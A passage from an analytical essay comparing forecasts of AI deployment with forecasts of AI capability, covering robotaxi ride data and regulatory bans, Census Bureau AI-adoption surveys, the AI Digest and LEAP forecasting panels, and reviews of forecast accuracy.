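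Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed state data for the third quarter of 2026 and found that Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% from the previous quarter while its rides fell by 3%. Cars had no rider on board for 47.9% of their miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, Waymo may be preparing new areas, or an earlier halt to freeway driving may have left cars badly placed. A forecaster who used miles to estimate rides would have wrongly concluded that rides rose that quarter.

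### When regulators withdraw permission

Cruise was Waymo's main American rival until a crash in October 2023. That August, California had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country within days. Earlier in 2023, General Motors had expected Cruise to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025, but it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A forecaster could not have predicted this from the trend in Cruise's rides, and the company's conduct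 after the crash mattered as much as the driving.

California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard", and will lift it only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, but continued on ordinary streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

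The department imposed the ban because Waymo's cars kept making the same kind of mistake near construction workers, after similar incidents in May. The decision did not depend on Waymo's crash rate, which Hubbard found was lower per mile in the California data for July to September than in any other of the seven quarters on record. A forecaster who expected regulators to grant permission based on average safety would not have predicted the ban.

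After the May incidents, Waymo stopped freeway driving for more than two months. By Hubbard's calculation, its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, then rose to a record of about 357,000 a week in September, after freeway driving resumed. If the November ban has a similar effect, it will delay growth by months, a less serious setback than Cruise's suspension.

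### Predictions for 2027 and 2030

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in Level 4 vehicles. They estimated the share in the last quarter of 2024 at 0.27%. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7% | 20% |
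| Superforecasters | 2% | 8% |
| Public | 5% | 12% |

The median expert was unsure, giving a 25% chance that the driverless share of rides in 2030 would be below 8% and a 25% chance that it would be above 35%. Optimists pointed to Waymo's safety record and rapid growth, and thought that Tesla could add cars much faster because it already had the factories. Sceptics cited snow, resistance from drivers, differing state rules and a long history of broken promises. One expert assumed that Waymo's fleet would keep growing at the rate planned for 2026, from 1,500 cars to 3,500. At that rate, Waymo would provide 1.4% of rides at the start of 2028 and 18% at the start of 2031, not counting any rides from Tesla.

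Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the study, explained his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He first checked whether the definition of Level 4 might change and whether the organisers would calculate the final share the same way as the 0.27%. That starting figure covered only Waymo, and other companies might publish less data. He then compared how earlier technologies had spread and judged that driverless cars were near the start of the steep part of an S-curve.

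For the growth rate, he used Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis, which suggested that rides were doubling every year. His median forecasts, 2.2% at the end of 2027 and 17.3% at the end of 2030, match three and six doublings from 0.27%. He considered faster growth, but thought optimists overlooked how many cars companies would have to build and pay for, and how many separate regulators they would have to satisfy.

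Finally, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. The forecast might prove too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned cars already on the road into robotaxis, or too high if an accident caused a backlash. A single year without growth would halve his 2030 forecast to 8.6%, close to the median superforecaster's 8%. A larger accident like the Cruise crash could therefore account for most of the difference between the two forecasts.

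None of these forecasts has resolved, but we can roughly check them. Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so a share of 0.27% implies a market of about 56 million rides a week. If the market is still that size, half a million rides a week is 0.9% of it, a little below the 1.1% that Mayland's doubling would give for the end of 2026. The superforecasters' 2% for 2027 would take about 1.1 million rides a week, and the experts' 7% would take nearly 4 million. Waymo's rides in California grew by only 50% in the year to September, so reaching even 2% would require faster growth elsewhere or many rides from Tesla and other companies.

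## What American businesses said they would do with AI, and what they did

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has regularly asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Together, the answers to the second question form a deployment forecast, which can be checked against the answers to the first question six months later. Ordinary businesses have less reason to exaggerate their plans for AI than the people who set dates for driverless cars, most of whom had cars or shares to sell.

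The Census Bureau surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, 200,000 every two weeks, so each firm is surveyed once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The survey covers only businesses with employees, and in the headline figures a firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI, and about 10% said so by late 2025.

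### Expected and actual use

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, published in July 2026, Highfill and Samuels compared the two sets of answers for 2023 to 2026. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles America's national accounts. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and most recently close to expectations. On average, firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, but accuracy varied greatly between industries.

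An average miss of up to 2 points does not show much forecasting skill, because always predicting no change would also have been within 2 points on average. The national rate rose by about 6 points between September 2023 and September 2025, or 1.6 points every six months.

In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Growth was little more than half of what firms expected, but because so few used AI then, they missed by only about half a percentage point. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. This forecast was clearly better than predicting no change, which would have missed by more than 3 points, since the rate was between 17 and 18% when firms made the forecast.

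Firms' expectations also rose before actual use sped up. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, moved the expectations forward by six months and plotted them against actual use. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old pace. Actual use sped up about six months later, at the start of 2025. A forecaster who had only extended the past trend in use would have missed this. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use had reached that level, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

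Most of the firms that expect to use AI in six months already use it, so the forecast is easier than it looks, and the uncertain part is how many others will start. In November 2025, 17.3% of firms used AI, and firms expected that share to rise by about 4 points. By the middle of May it had risen 3.3 points, to 20.6%. The forecast was too high by less than a point, or about a fifth of the actual growth.

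The totals also hide mistakes that cancel out. Suppose 210 of 1,000 wholesalers say they will use AI. Six months later 210 do, but 40 of these had said no, and 40 of those who had said yes never started. The total is right even though 80 firms were wrong. The total is good enough for forecasting national adoption, but a software company deciding which wholesalers to call can't rely on each firm's answer.

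Firms' forecasting errors cancel out less within a single industry than across the whole economy. At the end of 2025, firms in finance and in professional and technical services still expected AI use to grow more slowly than they later reported. Some of these misses may be noise, because Goldschlag puts the standard errors for industries at 1 to 3 percentage points, and in November 2025 firms in these two industries expected increases of only about 3 points.

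Highfill and Samuels describe the overall pattern as a "learning curve", meaning that firms got better at judging their own use of AI, but they want more data before treating this as confirmed. The newest data suggest the opposite. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months stayed between 20% and 23%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In early November 2026, six months after the last of those surveys, 25.0% of firms were using it. Even the highest expectation was 2 points too low, and firms had foreseen at most about two-thirds of the growth since May. The good forecasts in between may have been partly due to steady growth, which is easy to predict.

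### How the survey itself changed the trend

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census figures titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share using AI had fallen from a peak of about 14% in July to about 12% by August.

Part of the dip may have come from a change in which businesses were answering. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* says that a new sample is picked every year, and the 2025 sample began on 14 July, about when the dip began. A government shutdown then stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, and the Bureau changed the question when the survey resumed, so the old series ended too soon for anyone to tell whether the fall was real.

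Until then, the Bureau had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The new question asked about use "in any of its business functions". A wholesaler that used AI only to book its invoices should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The national rate jumped from about 10% to 17.3%, though firms had hardly changed what they were doing. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticized the old question for its "confusing econ-speak" and for missing AI used in finance, sales and customer service. Ramp sells payment cards and expense software and publishes a rival measure of adoption, but its criticism seems fair.

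Figures from the new question are a poor continuation of the old series. Goldschlag found that the gap between the two measures varied a lot by industry, so multiplying all the old figures by 1.7 would not make them comparable with the new ones. A forecaster who predicted in early 2025 that the Census rate would pass 15% by the end of the year would have been right only because the question changed. To be checkable, a forecast based on a survey needs to specify the question's wording as well as the source.

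Measured by the new question, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. If large firms did slow down in the summer of 2025, the slowdown didn't last. Smaller firms are far behind. In October the lowest rate was 21.1%, among firms with five to nine employees.

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. An executive order issued in September required the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the question now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that 24.6% of firms reported using AI in the last survey with the old name, which covered 21 September to 4 October. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and 25.0% in the next.

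The dip of 0.4 points is well within the usual noise, since the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same. Still, the rate had been rising by about half a point per survey, so the new name may have made a few firms less likely to report using AI. In health care, reported use dropped by 3 points with the new name, after rising by almost 3 in the survey before.

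The national rate rose by about half a percentage point a month from November 2025 to mid-July 2026, then by about a point a month until early October. The Bureau's previous yearly sample ended on 26 July, so the faster growth appears only among the new firms. The first survey after the switch was only 0.3 points higher than the last one before it, which suggests that the new sample did not simply contain more AI users. Growth probably did speed up, but firms' expectations turned out too low in the same period, and some of that error could come from the change of sample.

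### Why other measures are two to four times higher

Other organisations publish much higher figures for business adoption. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with Ramp's index and a yearly survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The table adds a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

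| Measure and date | Share using AI | Whom it covers | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | 24.6% | American businesses with employees | Any business function, in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | American businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for an AI product or service that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Firms in four countries | An executive reports that the firm uses AI |
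| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Organisations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function |

Much of the difference comes from firm size. Most American businesses are small, and a large organisation counts as a user if even one department uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. In McKinsey's survey, 36% of respondents work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

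Firm size cannot explain the whole gap between the consultancy and Census figures, because the Census rate is only 40.7% even among firms with 250 or more employees. Managers who answer a consultancy's questions about AI are probably more interested in it than most managers. The Census rate may also be lower because some respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. In the early October figures for health care, 27.6% of businesses said yes, 63.0% said no, and 9.4% gave neither answer. Excluding that last group would raise the rate to 30.5%.

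Ramp tracks what firms pay for, so its data don't depend on what survey respondents know. But its sample consists of businesses that chose Ramp's payment software, and they may be quicker than others to buy new software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports from this index that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI, which is true only if Ramp's customers resemble other businesses. Payment data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software, so Ramp will record nothing if the wholesaler's accounting package starts to read invoices with AI at no extra charge. But it will count the wholesaler as a user if the firm pays for a chatbot subscription that nobody opens.

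British businesses report using AI much more than American ones, but most of the gap probably comes from how the two governments choose and question businesses. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. It found that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, according to Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The American rate in the same months was between 17 and 20%. British firms are unlikely to be so far ahead, because British workers use AI less than American ones. ONS, Britain's statistics office, cites research in which about 36% of British workers and 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026.

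The forecast from an S-shaped curve depends on which of these figures it is fitted to, because adoption is almost complete by McKinsey's measure, while the Census measure shows that three-quarters of American businesses have yet to start using AI. The Census survey is the best of these sources for forecasting how many businesses will use AI, because its sample represents businesses of every size and it repeats the same question every two weeks, except when the wording is changed. It is a poor guide to how much AI the economy uses, for which developers' revenue is more informative.

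### Why some firms don't use AI

When the Census Bureau first added detailed questions about AI, in the winter of 2023–24, the reason that non-users gave most often was that it did not apply to their business. Such firms may still adopt AI later. In Britain, adoption doubled in about a year, so many firms that had no use for AI in early 2025 must have found one since. A forecaster who assumed that such firms would never adopt AI would have set the ceiling on British adoption too low.

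Starting to use AI also takes little preparation. Tabarrok reports that 64% of American firms using AI changed nothing about their business to do so. About 15% trained their staff, another 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired someone with AI skills. Firms that change nothing can adopt AI quickly, but they may gain little until they reorganise their work, like the factories that bought electric motors but kept their old shafts.

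### What AI has done inside firms

So far, most firms report no effect from AI. Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs. Over 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee. More than two-thirds used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only an hour and a half.

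The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers:

| | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Weighting firms by their number of employees gives almost the same result, so the average does not hide big cuts at a few large employers. But managers had to guess how many people they would employ without AI. A manager whose firm has stopped hiring trainees may well answer "no change", so these figures are compatible with the fall in young workers' employment that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in the occupations most exposed to AI.

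AI is taking over more tasks in the few firms where it does work that employees used to do. About 10% of the firms using AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do, while 44% said it supplemented an employee's work. Since about a fifth of firms use AI, that 10% is only about 2% of all businesses. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two surveys.

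Highfill and Samuels also investigated whether firms got what they wanted from AI. They compared the reasons early adopters gave for using it between 2016 and 2018 with later changes in productivity, labour and other inputs in each industry. Productivity grew relatively fast in industries where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services, which was the clearest success. In industries where firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly. Those industries did use more capital and buy fewer services from other companies, so perhaps AI replaced some outside contractors instead of employees. Industries where more firms gave reasons for using AI also tended to spend more on research and development.

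This is weak evidence for either conclusion. Few firms used AI in those years, so their results would barely affect the figures for a whole industry, and productivity could have grown faster for many other reasons. AI in 2016 was also much less capable than later systems and could not, for example, write an email. Still, the evidence gives no reason to assume that firms that adopt AI to cut labour will end up cutting it.

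The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, more than three times what Acemoglu predicted for ten years, although the executives were thinking of sales per employee and Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity. They expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so nearly all of the predicted gain has to come from firms that already use it.

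Yotzov and colleagues defend this method by arguing that nobody, including AI developers, knows enough to predict the effects in every part of the economy, while executives know their own firms. The Census record supports this argument for forecasts of adoption six months ahead. It offers less support for forecasts of effects three years ahead, because those depend on what future models can do and how competitors respond, and executives have no special knowledge of either. American employees, who also know their firms, expect AI to raise employment at those firms by 0.5%. These forecasts will be hard to check, because a firm's payroll in 2029 will not show how many people it would have employed without AI.

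## Forecasts of test scores and of revenue, compared

The firms in the Census survey forecast only their own use of AI, so nobody can compare their record with forecasts of capability. A fair comparison needs the same people to forecast both deployment and capability for the same date. The website AI Digest ran such a survey, in which 421 people forecast benchmark scores, AI developers' revenue and public concern for the end of 2025. Cotra, who had doubts about the survey's revenue figures, finished third.

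### The AI Digest survey

Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers, who had recruited most participants through X and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters of participants had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. One would expect such a group to overestimate AI.

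| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
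| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The organisers also asked about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. The rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks also rose, which participants had thought only 30% likely. Nobody could resolve a question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

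Epoch AI concluded that participants were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% around the time the survey opened. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among participants who answered before that, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Fifteen people who answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), did much worse, with a median of 65.7%.

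The Cybench forecast was too low partly because many participants expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which could bring them scrutiny. This expectation about companies' behaviour made a forecast of capability less accurate.

The revenue question started from an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applied to the better end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion, that growth would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Some participants may also have forecast revenue for the whole year instead of the annualised rate at its end, but only two of the 33 who explained their reasoning had clearly done so. Mostly, participants failed to foresee that revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

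Participants overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Some of those with the highest forecasts expected job losses or fears about AI safety to alarm people. The actual figure is equivalent to only about six people in a poll of 1,000, so sampling error could change it a good deal.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception matters because the revenue question is the only one in the survey that measures how much customers will pay for AI.

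### The same errors on another scale

Revenue was nearly double its forecast, while the Cybench score was only about a third higher than its own. But a percentage score cannot double from 62%, so comparing these ratios makes the revenue forecast look worse than it was. A better method is to convert a score p into log-odds,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

and revenue into its ordinary logarithm. Growth along a logistic curve is then a straight line in log-odds, and exponential growth is a straight line in logs, so one can measure how far each quantity moved along its natural path. For Cybench, the log-odds were −0.62 at the start, 0.49 in the forecast and 1.52 in the outcome. Participants therefore predicted a rise of 1.11, and the actual rise was 2.14. For revenue, the predicted rise was ln(16/4.7), or 1.23, and the actual rise was ln(30.4/4.7), or 1.87.

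| Question | Predicted change | Actual change | Error | Predicted change as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 3.49 | 3.52 | −0.03 | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1.79 | 1.24 | +0.55 | 144% |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 | −0.57 | 73% |
| Revenue | 1.23 | 1.87 | −0.64 | 66% |
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 | −1.03 | 52% |
| Public concern | 1.51 | 0.33 | +1.18 | 456% |

The table leaves out RE-Bench because its scores are not percentages. On this scale, the Cybench forecast was clearly worse than the revenue forecast, and the errors for OSWorld and SWE-Bench Verified were almost as large as the error for revenue. The outdated baseline accounts for about half of the revenue error. If participants had applied the same growth to the correct figure, the error would have been 0.33, smaller than for every benchmark in the table except FrontierMath. Public concern has the largest error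 of all on this scale, although its forecast was off by only 1.4 percentage points.

The conversion is imperfect because a doubling of the odds of solving a task may not be as surprising as a doubling of revenue. The last column avoids this problem by comparing each forecast with the actual change, but the result depends on the starting value. The predicted rise on SWE-Bench Verified was about twice the actual rise when measured from o3's score of 71.7%.

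Forecasts on different scales can be compared by how often participants' own 80% intervals contained the outcome. Between 111 and 149 participants gave a valid interval for each question. These intervals contained the outcome 86 to 87% of the time for RE-Bench, SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The figure was 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Revenue therefore surprised participants more than any benchmark did, relative to how sure they had been.

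This is the best evidence in the survey that deployment was harder to forecast, but it comes from a single question. All 111 people who gave an interval for revenue saw the same outdated baseline, and the same surge in sales affected the accuracy of all their forecasts, so their errors are far from independent.

People are overconfident about AI's capabilities as well as its revenue. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Their intervals for how well AI would do in programming contests were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

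### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest survey covered one year, and most of its participants were volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the forecasts for driverless rides, is larger and will run for at least three years. According to Murphy and colleagues, its first members were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

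The institute invited people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers. About 28% of those who agreed had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of the invited group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, which hardly changed the results. The Forecasting Research Institute also found only about as many significant differences between economists, computer scientists and the other expert groups as chance would produce.

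Panellists answer five or six questions a month. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, which mark the middle half of the outcomes they consider likely. Each question specifies how the institute will resolve it. For the share of working hours assisted by AI, it will use the next version of a St. Louis Fed study, taking the midpoint if the study gives a range. If there is no new version, it will choose a similar study, and if none exists, it will ask the panel for an estimate.

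The institute will resolve some questions by polling the panel, because they have no outside source. For one of these, experts forecast what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to the forum discussion *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be almost certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect a fifth of colleagues to say that it was.

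### What the panel got wrong

The panel's capability forecasts have mostly been too low. In mid-2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to be 31% at the end of that year, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23 to 41%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. That is above the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030, which was 93%.

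When the best score was 19%, some forecasters argued that AI was already approaching the flat top of an S-curve. Like the companies that fitted the Bass model to their first few years of sales, they had trouble locating a ceiling from early data. But part of the later rise may come from a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after it are not strictly comparable.

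The panel did no better on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the previous leaders one each. Each problem was therefore worth about 7 points, which makes the score hard to forecast precisely but doesn't explain why a model reached the 2030 forecast years early.

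In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon for 80% rather than 50% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

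The deployment forecasts were also too low, but the one for working hours was based on a figure that was later revised upward. By Todd's account, most panellists expected AI to assist about 4% of American working hours at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. The institute had told them that the share in September 2024 was 2%, but a new version of the study behind that figure later gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. Panellists therefore expected the share to double, while measured from the revised figure it grew by about 39%. If they had doubled the revised figure instead, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is too high by about the same factor as their actual forecast was too low.

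The panel expected AI use at work to grow faster than it did, but its forecast of the level of use was too low because nobody knew the starting value. This problem is usually less severe in capability forecasts, because anyone can look up the best score on a benchmark, while economists have to estimate the intensity of use from surveys that they later revise.

For 2030, the median expert expects AI to assist 18% of working hours, with a 25% chance that the share will be 9% or less. At the growth rate in the FRED Blog's figures, the share would be about 19% by then. Starting from Harvard's lower figure for August 2026, with the slower growth it implies, the share would be just under 10%. Both outcomes are still quite possible and consistent with the experts' forecasts.

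Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. The forecast was too low, which again is not the error one would expect from the conventional wisdom about AI's usefulness.

These comparisons cover individual questions, and people are most likely to write about the forecasts that turned out badly. A score for the whole panel on every resolved question would be better evidence.

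### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Todd, a writer and panel member, reviewed forecasts from early 2025 to October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some of them did worse than that judgement suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Almost a year after that date, the strongest models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

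*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecasts both capability and revenue. It describes an unusually fast takeoff, and Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. Yet it put the annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 at $38 billion, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, 1.7 times as much. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it in the meantime. The scenario described what Kokotajlo and his co-writers thought was the single most likely course of events, not a median forecast, so we can infer little from an error in one number about how uncertain they were.

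Todd's own forecasts were wrong mainly about capability. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which AI had passed a year earlier, and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. Task length, working hours and revenue are still within the intervals he forecast, though his median of $225 billion for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high.

He gives two reasons for his errors on benchmarks. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The same problem of scale affects the scoring of forecasts.

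The largest miss, of about 28 years, was in mathematics, and no deployment forecast in Todd's review missed by nearly as much. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between difficult problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. The median expert on the panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

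His review is limited by its timing, as well as by having a single author who chose the questions. He scored the forecasts in October, though several were for the end of 2026. A record score or rising revenue can pass a forecast months early and show that it was too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until its date arrives. The superforecasters' $90 billion had proved too low by July, while Todd's $225 billion could not be proved too high before the end of December. Any review written before the deadline will therefore tend to find more forecasts that were too low than too high. The questions for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and the forecasts for those also tended to be too low.

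Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no big effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. This was a safe forecast, but it is worth including because a review of only revenue and benchmark scores would omit the effects furthest from the technology.

### The tournament of 2022

An older tournament shows that people were underestimating AI's capabilities before ChatGPT became famous. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved.

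Four of these were about how well AI would do on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

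The same forecasters expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

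The error on carbon removal, which is a deployment forecast, is far larger as a ratio than any error in the AI Digest survey. This is only weak evidence that deployment is harder to forecast, because the amount of carbon removed depends on a handful of plants and a few delays can change it many times over, whereas AI revenue comes from millions of customers. Deployment errors also go in both directions. A forecaster who learned from carbon removal to discount optimistic plans would have underestimated AI revenue in 2025 by even more.

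Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. The rules may do less well in a period like 2025, when revenue grew faster than most forecasters had extrapolated.

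### A sceptic's predictions

People who predicted that AI would fail commercially have a poor record so far. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked claims by Zitron, whom he describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow.

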